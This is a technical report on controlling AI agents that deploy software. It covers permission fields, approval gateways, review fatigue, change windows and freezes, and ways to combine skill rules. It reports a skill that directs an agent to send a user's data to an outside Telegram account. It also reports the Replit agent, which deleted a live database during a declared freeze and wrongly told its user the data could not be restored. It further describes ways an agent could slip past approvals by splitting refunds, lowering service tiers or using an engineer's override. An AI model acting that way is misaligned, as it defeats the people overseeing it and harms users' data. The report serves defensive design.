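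Half of the skills contained evidence that they could run shell commands, 31% that they could send data over the network, and 13% that they could reach credentials such as passwords. Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with readable frontmatter used allowed-tools to list their tools. Of these lists, 59% left out something the skill could do, 39% included something it did not appear to need, and 22% matched. Some lists had both problems.

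Pandey and colleagues call the omissions understatement, but they acknowledge that an omission leaves the confirmation prompts in place. A skill author who deliberately left the deployment command off the list to keep its prompt would count among the 59%. The 39% are more worrying, because those lists remove prompts for tools the skill doesn't need. In both cases, a reviewer can't rely on allowed-tools to learn what a skill can reach. The allowed-tools field also has no term for access to credentials, which the proposed SkillGuard framework would cover with a permission manifest.

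The percentages are rough. Metano Labs, where three of the five authors work, built the scanner, and no outside party has checked its labels. The sample also left out the most and least popular skills. A skill that can run a shell may seldom do so. The sandbox sessions recorded shell use for only 518 skills, about one in twelve, although a single session uses only part of what a skill can do.

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied what skills do beyond the task at hand. One example, a skill called deep-work, is supposed to record a user's work sessions on her own computer and chart them. When she asks for last week's chart, the skill also instructs the agent to send the report, details of her computer and its command history to an outside Telegram account.

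SkillScope defines a sensitive action as over-privileged if the user's request does not authorise it or if the task can be completed without it. To test the second condition, SkillScope runs the skill once as written and once without the action, and a language model judges whether the second run still achieves what the user asked for. In a test on 200 human-labelled skills, SkillScope found 95 of the 100 over-privileged ones and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 100.

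SkillScope examined 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and confirmed over-privileged behaviour in 6,590, just under 10%. At least some of that behaviour came from the written instructions in 5,541 of these skills and from scripts in 1,498, so a reviewer who read only the code would miss most cases. A role check would miss them too. For example, if a deployment skill told the agent to send release logs to an outside address, the agent could do so whenever an authorised deployer ran the skill.

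Necessity is an awkward test for governance steps, though. A release can succeed without anyone checking the change window, so a script that checks it could count as unnecessary. SkillScope probably wouldn't flag the script, because it first excludes actions that fit the skill's stated purpose. But an author who uses necessity to decide what to cut from a skill could remove its safeguards.

Wu and colleagues also tried rewriting skills so that an over-privileged action runs only when the user's request calls for it. This cut the number of cases in their test set by 88.56%, from 472 to 54. All 249 legitimate tasks could still be completed, compared with only 144 when they deleted the actions instead. However, the model has to interpret the conditions written in SKILL.md, and in some of the remaining cases the agent overlooked the condition among the surrounding instructions.

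## Human approval for high-tier services

A program can check a role in milliseconds, but an approval may have to wait until someone gets out of a meeting. Software has to hold the deployment call until the person approves it, then release that exact call. Bakal's deployment skill requires approval for Tier-1 services but doesn't specify how to hold the call or match it to the approval.

### The approval sequence

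Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, sets out a design for agents that manage Kubernetes, software that runs programs across large groups of machines. Nobody has yet measured how well the design works. Every tool call passes through a gateway, a separate service that can hold or refuse it. In one example, an agent proposes a restart after an alert about rising errors in a checkout service. The gateway's policy requires approval for restarts in production, so the gateway holds the call until an on-call engineer approves it.

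For the payment service, the sequence would be:

1. The agent requests the deployment of version 4.2.0, and the gateway looks up the service's tier in the catalogue.
2. The gateway checks the role and the hours, so that nobody has to consider a call it would refuse anyway. The service is in Tier 1 and has no approval for this call, so the gateway needs one.
3. The gateway stores the call and tells the harness that it is pending.
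4. The gateway sends the request and the evidence for it to the approver group.
5. A release manager decides, and the gateway records her name, her decision, the time and the evidence she saw.
6. If she approves, the gateway checks all the conditions again and runs the stored call. If she refuses, it returns a rejection with her reason.

In step 6, the gateway should run its stored copy of the call rather than ask the agent to resend it, because a model may write slightly different arguments the second time.

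In Podala Narasimha's design, the approver sees who made the request, the reason for it, the exact arguments and a dry-run diff, which lists the changes the command would make without making them. The reason usually comes from the model, so the approver should check it. For a release, the approver also needs the test results and the plan for undoing it. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a review of research on agents that operate networks and IT systems, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) recommend recording the approver's role, the decision, and the diff, checks and rollout plan the approver reviewed.

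Most existing tools show much less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that the typical approval prompt in production tools is a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A prompt that reads "deploy payment 4.2.0" has the same fault, because it doesn't show the approver what has changed since the last version.

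### Waiting for an answer

Bakal lists three ways to handle approval. With blocking approval, the agent waits. With deferred approval, it works on other tasks and returns once someone approves. With conditional approval, it needs a person's approval only when the request crosses a risk threshold. The Tier-1 rule is already conditional, since the tier determines whether anyone has to approve, but the company still has to choose between blocking and deferred approval.

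Blocking is simpler, but even a short absence by the approver can hold up the agent's whole task. Deferring avoids the delay, but the agent's other work may undermine the request. For example, the agent might release a new version of the invoice service while the payment release is awaiting approval. If payments depend on invoices, the approver would then be reviewing test results from a combination of versions that is no longer running.

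Tallam's design has separate operations for pausing and escalating a call. A paused call resumes when its condition becomes true or its timeout runs out, so if a company used pausing for approvals, a release could go ahead simply because a manager missed the message. An escalated call resumes only when the approver responds, so approvals should use escalation. If nobody answers by the deadline, the gateway should cancel the request or pass it to another approver.

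Besides saying yes or no, the approver in Tallam's design can change the arguments or let the agent continue with fewer permissions. For the payment service, she might allow the canary deployment to 5% of traffic but withhold permission to move the rest.

### When the tier is wrong

If a service has no tier listed, the request goes to a person, but a wrong tier is harder to catch because the lookup appears to succeed. If the catalogue wrongly lists the payment service as Tier 2, the gateway releases the request without human approval and reports no error, so the mistake can go unnoticed for months.

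Tiers can also become outdated. A team might launch a currency converter as a Tier-3 experiment, and a year later the payment service may be unable to work without it. To catch this, a company can run a nightly check for lower-tier services that a Tier-1 service depends on. It should also restrict who may edit tiers, since an agent that can change the catalogue could lower a service's tier and then deploy it without human approval.

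### What an approval covers

Podala Narasimha ties each approval to a hash of the tool and its arguments and gives it an expiry time. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a longer piece of data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different string. When the manager approves, the gateway stores:

**h = hash(tool, arguments)** and an expiry time **e**

Just before running a call, the program calculates the call's hash, h′, and proceeds only if h′ = h and the time is earlier than e. It has to write the arguments in a fixed order each time, or identical calls could produce different hashes.

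Suppose the agent requests approval at 10:05 to deploy version 4.2.0 of the payment service. The manager approves it at 10:20, and the approval lasts an hour. At 10:30 a developer finds a bug and publishes version 4.2.1, which the agent then tries to deploy. The version number is one of the hashed arguments, so the hash no longer matches the approved one and the gateway requires a new approval.

Suppose the developer fixes the bug but publishes the new build under the old label, 4.2.0. The call's arguments haven't changed, so their hash still matches and the gateway deploys a build that nobody approved. To prevent this, the call should identify the build by its digest, a hash of the software package itself.

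| What happens after approval | Call names a version label | Call names the build's digest |
|---|---|---|
| Agent requests 4.2.1 instead | New approval needed | New approval needed |
| Developer replaces the build labelled 4.2.0 | Unapproved build runs | Only the approved build can run |
| Another team changes the production database | Call runs | Call runs |
| More than an hour passes | New approval needed | New approval needed |

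The database change gets through in both cases because the arguments describe only the release, not the system it will run on. A short expiry time reduces this risk. The gateway could also repeat the dry run just before execution and request approval again if the diff has changed since the manager saw it.

Podala Narasimha's binding stops anyone from using an approval for a different action, but the paper does not address repeating the same action before the approval expires. Redeploying the same build may be harmless, but paying the same refund again loses money, so the gateway should mark each approval as used.

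Bakal's skill makes one call to deploy the canary and another to move all traffic, so under exact binding, an approval for the canary does not cover the full release. The company could ask for approval twice, which takes more of the approver's time but lets her review ten minutes of error rates before every customer gets the new version. It could also let one approval list both calls, which is a small case of approving a whole sequence.

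### Which actions need approval

Bakal's rule depends on the importance of the service. Podala Narasimha's depends on the type of action and the environment:

| Type of action | Development | Staging (the rehearsal environment) | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe, such as reading logs | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose, such as drafting a change or doing a dry run | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, because a person reviews and merges the change |
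| Act, such as restarting a service | Automatic | Notify someone | Approval |
| Destroy, such as deleting a service | Approval | Approval | Denied |

Under this table, search service releases need approval, just as payment releases do. A company that wanted fewer approval requests could divide the production column by tier and require approval only for actions on Tier-1 services.

The paper's sample policy treats a service as production if its namespace, a named section of the Kubernetes system, begins with "prod-", and it requires approval to restart that service. A production namespace called "payments-prod" would not match this rule, but the policy denies any call that no rule allows, so the restart would be blocked rather than run without approval. This default also blocks restarts in development, which makes the sample stricter than the table.

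A list of tools that need approval can miss other ways to get the same result. Tallam describes a support agent that needs approval for refunds above a threshold but can also issue credits. If the threshold is $200, the agent could give a customer six credits of $150, or $900 in total, without approval. Tallam proposes attaching the approval rule to an effect, which the paper calls the "disburse-value" capability. Refunds, credits and account upgrades that are worth money all use this capability.

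This stops the agent from evading the rule by switching tools, but Tallam applies it to every action that disburses value, so even a $5 credit needs a person's approval. Tallam acknowledges that escalating too much makes the support service worse. To keep the threshold, the program could add up what each customer has received over the past 30 days and ask for approval when the next payment would take the total above $200. The first $150 credit would go through, and the second would need approval because it would bring the total to $300.

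Releases have the same problem. An agent might change how the payment service behaves by editing its configuration or switching on a dormant feature, without calling the deployment tool. A rule about effects would require approval for any call that changes a Tier-1 service in production. Someone would then have to label every tool with its effects, and the gateway should require approval for any unlabeled tool. Exact binding is still useful under such a rule because the hash limits each approval to the call it was given for.

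### The governance gradient

Bakal wants people to approve less as scripts check more. On what the paper calls the governance gradient, skills range from fully autonomous, such as code formatting, to fully under human control, such as irreversible production changes. In between are skills that only notify someone, or that run alone during business hours and need approval at other times. A skill's position depends on factors such as its permissions, the service's tier, its record of successful runs and above all its validator coverage, the share of its governance requirements that scripts can verify. A skill can run alone if its coverage is complete but needs full human oversight if it has no validators.

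Scripts are better than people at some of this work. A validator can confirm that all 400 tests passed faster and more consistently than a manager who opens the test report for every release. The manager can then spend her time judging whether the release is a good idea. Podala Narasimha points out that a policy can forbid arguments known to be bad but can't determine whether a permitted restart is wise.

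Coverage, though, measures how many requirements have a check, not whether the checks are right or how much damage a failure would do. In Bakal's deployment skill, scripts check two of the four rules in the governance line. If scripts also checked the role and the approval record, coverage would reach 100% and the gradient, taken literally, would let the skill run without a person, even though one of its rules requires one. Bakal may have included service tier as another factor to prevent this, but doesn't explain which factor takes precedence.

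A complete set of scripts can also miss a serious fault. Before Knight Capital's 2012 losses, all eight of its servers were running, but one had the wrong code. A validator that tested only whether each server responded could have passed all eight, and the requirement "check server health" would have counted as covered.

A good track record is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If each payment release had a 2% chance of causing a serious outage, there would still be about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of fifty clean releases in a row. A company that dropped human approval after fifty successes could easily be dropping it for a skill that causes an outage once every fifty releases on average. That risk might be acceptable for code formatting, but the company should keep human approval for payments because a single failure would do so much damage.

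### Approval fatigue

Human approval helps only if the approver reads the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve many actions stop paying close attention to them. Bilal and colleagues also point to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it), time pressure, and uncertainty about who is responsible.

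Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt partway through each session, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

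The testers were not working on their own projects and had little at stake. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most prompts with an automated classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They may prefer a different plan, but the figure suggests that people engage more with a plan for a whole piece of work than with a stream of single commands. A payment release with its evidence attached is closer to such a plan than to a single command.

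Some people stop reviewing altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 problem reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge. Some reports fell into both groups.

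The best evidence on how people's approval decisions change over months comes from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the increase, but the study did not measure its quality directly. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and taking a second look at long runs of approvals by one person.

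A long run of approvals is also a poor reason to remove the approval requirement. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than because they trust the agent more.

Nobody has yet published this kind of long-term evidence for people who approve an agent's changes to live systems. Bilal and colleagues, whose search ran to 28 August 2026, found no study whose main contribution was a long-term human-factors evaluation of an operational agent. Existing studies measure whether operators find an agent's diagnosis correct or readable, but not review fatigue or whether operators who delegate routine work lose the skill to take over when the agent fails.

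### How many approvals a team can handle

A company can estimate the load before it writes the rule. The weekly review time in hours is:

**L = n × r × a × m / 60**

Here n is the number of services that need approval, r is releases per service per week, a is approvals per release, and m is minutes per review.

A hypothetical company has 200 services, 20 of them in Tier 1, and releases each service three times a week. A careful review takes 15 minutes. Two approvers share the work, and the change window gives each of them 35 hours a week, 70 in total.

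| Policy | Approvals per week | Review hours per week | Requests per approver per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approval per Tier-1 release | 60 | 15 | 6 |
| Separate approvals for the Tier-1 canary and full release | 120 | 30 | 12 |
| One approval per Tier-1 release, after agents triple the release rate | 180 | 45 | 18 |
| One approval for every production release | 600 | 150 | 60 |

The last policy needs more than twice the hours available. If the approvers did nothing else, they would have seven minutes per request. Each would also handle more than 50 requests a day, and at 50, Anthropic's testers were missing about 95% of dangerous commands. Production approvals are a different task, but a company would be unwise to assume that its managers won't make similar mistakes.

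The averages also don't show busy periods. Two approvers together can review eight requests an hour, so if ten arrive at 15:00, two will still be waiting when the window closes at 16:00. The approvers will be under pressure to rush all ten.

Tiers cut this load by removing requests that don't need a person. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) gives similar advice for coding agents: let low-risk actions proceed, require approval for risky ones and forbid some entirely. The tripled release rate is harder to handle, because agents make releases easier without making reviews quicker. A company can group several changes into one release, hire approvers or limit how often agents may release. If it does none of these, its approvers will probably spend less time on each request.

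### Requiring a person to start the skill

Claude Code's disable-model-invocation field is a much simpler gate that requires a person to start the skill by typing its name. Anthropic explains that users don't want Claude "deciding to deploy because your code looks ready". The field also keeps the skill's description out of the model's prompt until someone starts the skill. It prevents the skill from running when a scheduled task uses the skill as its prompt, and from being preloaded into subagents, the helper agents to which Claude delegates work.

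For the deployment skill, an engineer would type "/deploy payment" and the agent would carry out the steps. This reliably prevents the agent from using the skill to start a release that nobody asked for. It doesn't implement the Tier-1 rule, because the setting applies to the whole skill and treats "/deploy search" and "/deploy payment" alike. The setting doesn't provide separation of duties either, because the engineer who types the command is the requester. She also consents before the agent has run the tests or the canary, when she has little evidence to review.

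If Claude tries to start the skill anyway, Claude Code blocks the attempt and instructs Claude not to reproduce the deployment steps another way. Software enforces the block, but the instruction works only if the model follows it, so the deployment command still needs its own permission rule.

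## Change windows and freezes

The last condition in the deployment formula, W, is that the release falls within permitted hours. The hours in Bakal's skill take no account of public holidays, freezes or emergencies. A fuller test is:

**W = (H AND NOT F) OR E**

- **H**: is it a working day, at or after 09:00 and before 16:00 UTC? The program needs a clock, a time zone, the recurring hours and a list of holidays.
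- **F**: is a freeze in force for this service? The answer comes from the company's change calendar.
- **E**: has an authorised person declared an emergency exception for this release? The program looks for a record of one.

The hours written in the skill permit a release at 11:00 UTC on Friday 25 December 2026, and only a holiday list or a freeze would stop it.

The time should come from a server clock that the agent can't adjust, and the program should read it just before each deployment call. Models often misjudge whether an earlier answer is still good. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, built 1,864 conversations in which a user asks a final question about something the agent has already looked up. Each had three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before that question, and human annotators judged whether the agent should check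 again. Without timestamps, models scored about 50%, the same as guessing, and no model scored above 65% with them. Newer models may do better, and training aimed at the problem helped, but a company still shouldn't rely on an agent to notice that its last calendar check is out of date.

### Time zones and clock changes

Seven hours on five days make 35 of the week's 168 hours, about 21%. Where those hours fall in the working day depends on where the staff are:

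| Place | 09:00–16:00 UTC in January | 09:00–16:00 UTC in July |
|---|---|---|
| London | 09:00–16:00 | 10:00–17:00 |
| New York | 04:00–11:00 | 05:00–12:00 |
| California | 01:00–08:00 | 02:00–09:00 |
| Auckland | 22:00–05:00 the next day | 21:00–04:00 the next day |

If a company's engineers are all in California, releasing during Bakal's hours would mean almost nobody is at work to fix a failure.

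UTC has no daylight-saving time, so a window set in UTC opens at a different local time when the staff's clocks change. A window set in local time opens at the same hour all year, but the program needs a named zone such as "America/Los_Angeles", because a fixed offset of eight hours is wrong from March to November. Countries also change their clocks on different dates. In 2026 the United States moved to summer time on 8 March and Britain on 29 March, so for three weeks a window set in New York time opened an hour earlier than usual in London.

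Daylight saving time can disrupt night-time change windows. In New York, the hour from 01:00 to 02:00 happens twice on one Sunday in autumn, so a window set for that hour lasts twice as long. The hour from 02:00 to 03:00 is skipped on one Sunday in spring, so a window set for that hour doesn't open that day.

The program must also take the weekday and the hour from the same time zone. When it is 03:00 on a Monday in Auckland in January, it is 14:00 on Sunday in UTC. A program that read the weekday from the local clock and the hour from UTC would get 14:00 on Monday and permit a release that falls on Sunday in UTC.

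Cloud Deploy, Google's release service, avoids some of these errors by requiring a time zone. According to Google Cloud's *Restrict deploy behavior using policies*, Cloud Deploy policies list the hours when releases are forbidden, so a company would have to list the hours outside Bakal's window. The policy would block nine hours each weekday morning, eight each weekday evening and the whole weekend, a total of 133 hours a week. Google Cloud writes the end of a day as 24:00, and an author who typed 23:59 instead could leave the last minute before midnight open.

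### Releases that outlast the window

Bakal's skill checks the change window only before a deployment starts. If the agent sends 5% of traffic to a new version at 15:55, it has to watch the error rates for ten minutes and can't move the other 95% until 16:05. The deployment starts inside the window, but most customers get the new version after the window has closed.

If the program checks the time before every call, it refuses the second step at 16:05 and leaves 5% of customers on a version that nobody has finished testing. If this happens on a Friday, they stay on that version for about 65 hours, until Monday at 09:00.

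Suppose a release takes 20 minutes in all, including the ten-minute watch, and a rollback takes another 10. The company could choose among three rules:

| Rule | What the program tests | Release requested at 15:55 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-by | The release starts before 16:00 | Permit; it ends at 16:15 | Work continues after staff leave |
| Finish-by | The release is complete by 16:00 | Permit, then stop it at 16:00 | Stopping can leave the release half done |
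| Latest safe start | Enough time remains to finish or roll back | Refuse | Depends on a good estimate of duration |

The latest safe start is:

**s = c − (d + b)**

Here c is the closing time, d is the expected duration and b is the time set aside for a rollback. With the numbers above, s is 16:00 minus 30 minutes, or 15:30. This shortens the company's usable window by half an hour a day, or about 7%. An approval for the payment service can also arrive too late while the window is still open, so the approver should see the 15:30 deadline in the request.

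The company should set d long enough to cover nearly all past releases, say 95% of them. If it used the median, half of the releases that started at the last moment would run into the time reserved for a rollback.

The estimate should come from deployment records, not the model. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) compared models' estimates of how long they would need for 68 tasks with the actual times. The median estimate was about six times the actual duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. In six longer tasks with tools, such as debugging a project with several files, estimates were off by a factor of five to ten. A model that estimated two hours for a 20-minute release would start no releases after 13:50. Underestimates are worse for a change window. When asked afterwards, GPT-4o estimated 30 seconds for tasks that had run for ten minutes. Both models are now old, but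 a newer one still can't account for how busy the deployment system is unless it has that information.

Existing tools offer versions of all three rules. AWS maintenance windows for scheduled tasks have a cutoff, which AWS's *MaintenanceWindowIdentity* defines as the number of hours before the end of the window that it stops accepting new tasks. In an example from AWS's *Maintenance window scheduling and active period options*, a five-hour window accepts no new tasks in its last two hours. The cutoff has to be a whole number of hours, so the shortest one would end the deployment skill's releases at 15:00 instead of 15:30.

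By default, AWS lets running tasks continue past the cutoff. A company can choose to cancel them, but according to AWS's *cutoffBehavior*, cancelling some kinds of task only prevents new invocations. For commands, AWS sends a request to cancel but doesn't guarantee that the underlying process stops. A finish-by rule therefore depends on the system being able to stop work safely.

Argo CD, a tool that updates Kubernetes systems to match a configuration stored in a repository, calls each update a sync. Argo CD's *Sync Windows* describes an option called syncOverrun, which a company can set for each window to let an automatic sync that is already running continue after the window closes. If a freeze begins during the sync, the sync continues only if the option is also on for the freeze. A company could turn the option on for ordinary windows and leave it off for emergency freezes, so that routine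 releases could finish after closing time but an emergency freeze would stop them partway.

### Rollback

If the canary fails, Bakal's agent loads a separate rollback skill, but the example doesn't include that skill's rules. If the rollback skill has the same governance line as the deployment skill, the program will block a rollback at 16:02, and a faulty release could stay in place all weekend. The Tier-1 approval rule could delay a rollback of the payment service at any hour.

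Change windows limit new risks to hours when staff are available. A rollback usually removes a risk that customers already face, so it should require the deployer role but not an open window or advance approval. Rollbacks still need a limit, because an agent could otherwise deploy any old version at night and call it a rollback. The program can permit only the build that ran immediately before the current one, and take that build's digest from the deployment records instead of from the agent.

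Rolling back a release is not always safe. During Knight Capital's 2012 losses, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made things worse, because incoming orders then triggered the old function on those servers too. A new version may also have changed a database so that the previous version can't read it. The skill's author should mark such releases in advance, so that a person decides whether to roll them back.

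Google Cloud's *REST Resource* page for Cloud Deploy lists creating a release, advancing it to the next phase and rolling it back as separate actions that a policy can restrict. A policy that leaves the list of actions empty restricts all of them, so the shortest way to write a freeze also blocks rollbacks.

GitLab has a similar conflict in a rule unrelated to hours. The rule can stop an older deployment from overwriting a newer one, which is what a rollback does. GitLab's *Deployment safety* describes a separate setting, on by default, that lets people roll back by retrying an old deployment job. GitLab advises turning this setting off in sensitive projects, where staff must then roll back by running a new pipeline from the earlier code.

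After a rollback, the agent might notice that the payment service isn't on the latest version and redeploy the faulty one. GitLab freezes a single service on its Runway platform to keep automation from overwriting a manual rollback. A freeze on the payment service should block new releases until someone has found the fault.

### Emergency changes

Some urgent changes require a new build rather than a rollback. For example, if a security flaw in the payment service becomes public on a Saturday, waiting until Monday to deploy the fix leaves customers exposed. The exception, E, covers cases like this.

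The company should name in advance who may declare an emergency, such as the engineer leading the response to an incident. The program then checks that the declaration came from that person's account. A support ticket with "URGENT" in its title doesn't count as a declaration. Neither the agent nor the person requesting the release should be able to declare an emergency.

Each exception should cover one service and one build, and expire after a few hours. An exception satisfies only W in the formula. The role and the Tier-1 approval still apply, so the weekend rota has to include someone from the approver group. The record should include who declared the emergency, the time, the incident, the rule they set aside, the build, the expiry time and the result. Someone should review the record the next working day, partly to check whether people are using emergencies to avoid the window.

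In Cloud Deploy, overriding a policy requires its own permission, which Google Cloud suggests giving to the on-call engineer. To override a policy, the engineer types its name in the console or in a command-line option. Google Cloud logs requests that violate a policy, including those allowed by an override. It does not log compliant releases this way, so a full release history requires another log.

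If an agent uses the credentials of an engineer who may override policies, it can get past a freeze by adding the command-line option to a command that has just failed. The agent's own account should not have the override permission. Under the intersection rule, the agent then can't use the engineer's override permission either.

### Copied hours and live calendars

An author can copy the permitted hours into a skill or have the program query a change calendar each time. Copied hours help the agent plan, and they work when the calendar is down. But if an incident leader declares a freeze at 08:30, a skill that relies on copied hours will still permit a release at 10:00.

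Change Calendar, part of AWS Systems Manager, shows whether changes are allowed at a given time. One type of calendar is open by default and closes during its events, and the other is closed by default and opens during its events. AWS's *GetCalendarState* describes a request that returns OPEN or CLOSED for the present or any other time, along with the time when the state will next change. If the request names several calendars, it returns OPEN only if all of them are open.

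A company can express "H AND NOT F" with one calendar of each type. One is closed by default and has an event for each weekday's permitted hours (H). The other is open by default and has an event for each holiday or freeze (F).

| Time | Hours calendar | Freeze calendar | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 10:00 UTC, no freeze | Open | Open | OPEN |
| Tuesday 10:00 UTC, freeze declared at 08:30 | Open | Closed | CLOSED |
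| Saturday 11:00 UTC, no freeze | Closed | Open | CLOSED |

The same request could include a calendar for a second skill with different hours. The program can use the time when the calendars next open or close to calculate the latest safe start. If the calendars are open at 15:45 but will close at 16:00, the program refuses a release that needs 30 minutes because only 15 remain. Checking only whether the calendars will be open in 30 minutes is less safe, because they could close briefly in between.

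The two calendar types are easy to confuse. AWS lets users import events from Google, Outlook and iCloud calendars, which is convenient for adding public holidays. An imported Christmas Day event closes the freeze calendar but opens the hours calendar. AWS's *Updating a change calendar* warns that switching a calendar's default reverses the effect of its existing events. If someone switched the hours calendar to open by default, it would block releases during the permitted hours and allow them at night.

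A freeze can also begin during the ten-minute watch. The program can catch this by querying the calendar again before it moves the remaining traffic. According to AWS's *Getting the state of a change calendar*, AWS can also send a notification when a calendar changes state. The program could then react without repeated queries.

None of these tools covers every way to change production:

| Tool | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
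|---|---|---|
| AWS Change Calendar | Systems Manager actions that use the calendar, while it is closed | Releases through other tools, unless someone adds a query |
| Argo CD sync windows | Syncs of the applications that a window matches | Applications no window matches, manual syncs if the window permits them, and direct changes to the system |
| Cloud Deploy policies | The chosen actions on the chosen release pipelines | Other pipelines, and anyone with permission to override |
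| GitLab deploy freezes | Deployment jobs with a rule that reads the freeze | Jobs without that rule, and other projects |

A GitLab freeze blocks only deployment jobs that include the freeze rule, although GitLab states that no deployment can run during a freeze. Each freeze also covers a single project (GitLab, 2024), so a company with 200 services in separate projects would need to set a Christmas freeze 200 times or write a script to do it.

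Argo CD and Cloud Deploy can treat manual and automatic changes differently, and an agent's changes might count as manual. Google Cloud's example of a user's action is a release created from the command line, which is how an agent would probably create one. Argo CD might likewise treat a sync that an agent requests as manual. If a company freezes only automatic releases and trusts people to use their judgement, an agent could still make changes during the freeze. A freeze meant to stop automation should therefore cover both manual and automatic changes.

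### The Replit code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes software from plain-language requests. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze" that Lemkin had declared. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

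The freeze consisted of instructions to the model. SaaStr describes repeated requests to stop making changes, including eleven warnings in capital letters, and reports that Replit had no way to enforce them. The application also used one database for both development and live data, which Lemkin had not realised. When some queries returned nothing, the agent ran destructive commands that affected the live records. It later wrote that it had "panicked", but a model's later explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

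The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway and it worked, as The Register reported in an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). On 20 July he tried another freeze, and by his account the agent broke it within seconds. He concluded that users of such tools had no way to enforce a freeze.

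The Stack noted that Lemkin had not published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and said "production" was a grand word for a quickly built pet project. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". He said that Replit had begun separating development and production databases automatically and was working on a mode in which the agent could only plan and chat. CPO Magazine reported that he also offered Lemkin a refund and promised a postmortem.

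According to Replit's documentation, the agent now can't modify the production database. For most applications, it can read live data, but only through a read-only copy. This protects the records better than a freeze would, because it always applies and nobody has to declare it. Replit has also added a planning mode. According to Real Python, the agent in this mode drafts a list of tasks before it touches code or data.

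Neither change enforces a code freeze. SaaStr doubted in 2025 that a planning mode would do so, since it restricts the agent only while the user stays in that mode. The agent can still change the structure of the development database, and Replit applies those changes to production when the user publishes the application and approves them. The user therefore has to remember not to publish those changes during a freeze.

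## Combining the rules of several skills

A release often takes more than one skill. If version 5.0 of the payment service stores its records in a new format, somebody has to convert the database, and a company would probably write a separate migration skill for that. Each skill has its own rules, so the company has to decide what the two sets of rules require together.

### How skills form a chain

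Bakal describes two ways to join skills. In the first, each skill specifies what happens next. The deployment skill leads to a verification skill on success and to the rollback skill on failure, and an agent that lacks permission escalates to the team lead. In the second, the agent receives a broad task, such as releasing a new version of the payment service, splits it into subtasks and picks a skill for each. That sequence may run without anyone having reviewed it.

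The agent has only the current step's skill loaded, to keep the prompt short. This weakens Bakal's argument that written rules help an agent plan, because an agent that is still migrating the database can't see the deployment skill's permitted hours. A program has to read the rules of every skill in the chain in advance.

Bakal argues that a chain is safe "by construction" because it "inherits the union of all constituent validators", and compares this to the way well-typed functions combine into a type-safe program. In a typed language, the compiler compares each function's output with the next function's input, so it rejects a program that passes text to a function that takes a number. Pooling the validators of several skills does not compare each skill's output with the next skill's input.

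*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) sets out what the comparison would require when one agent hands work to another:

1. The first agent's output is of a type the second accepts.
2. What the first guarantees, together with what holds at the handoff, is enough to establish everything the second assumes.
3. Nothing the first may do is prohibited for the second.
4. If the first fails and recovers, the state it leaves still meets the second's assumptions.

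If the migration fails and the agent recovers by restoring the old database format, the deployment skill's advance checks can all still pass, because the time is within the permitted hours and the tests have succeeded. But version 5.0 can't read the old format, so the chain fails the fourth condition even though the agent ran every validator the chain inherited.

### Windows and roles that conflict

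Suppose the migration skill may run only on Sundays from 02:00 to 06:00 UTC, and the deployment skill only on weekdays from 09:00 to 16:00. Bakal's wording leaves unclear whether an inherited rule covers the whole chain or only the step it came from. If it covers the whole chain, a chain that uses both skills can never run, because the two windows don't overlap.

| How the hours apply | Order | Result |
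|---|---|---|
| Both windows to the whole chain | Either | No hour satisfies both, so the chain never runs |
| Each window to its own step | Migrate, then deploy | Old code runs on the new database for at least 27 hours, from Sunday 06:00 to Monday 09:00 |
| Each window to its own step | Deploy, then migrate | New code runs on the old database for at least 34 hours, from Friday 16:00 to Sunday 02:00 |

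These are the shortest gaps. A release on Monday at 09:00 would wait 137 hours for its migration, and a freeze could add days to the gap in either order.

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for enforcing rules on agents as they run, requires an agent to meet every hard constraint and refers the case to a person when no action meets them all. An agent also inherits the constraints of the agent that called it. If a deployment agent called a migration agent, the deployment agent's weekday rule would therefore block the Sunday migration, and a person would have to resolve the conflict. Besanson wants people to settle such conflicts when they write the rules, or else on escalation, because nobody could audit a solution that agents negotiated in ordinary language.

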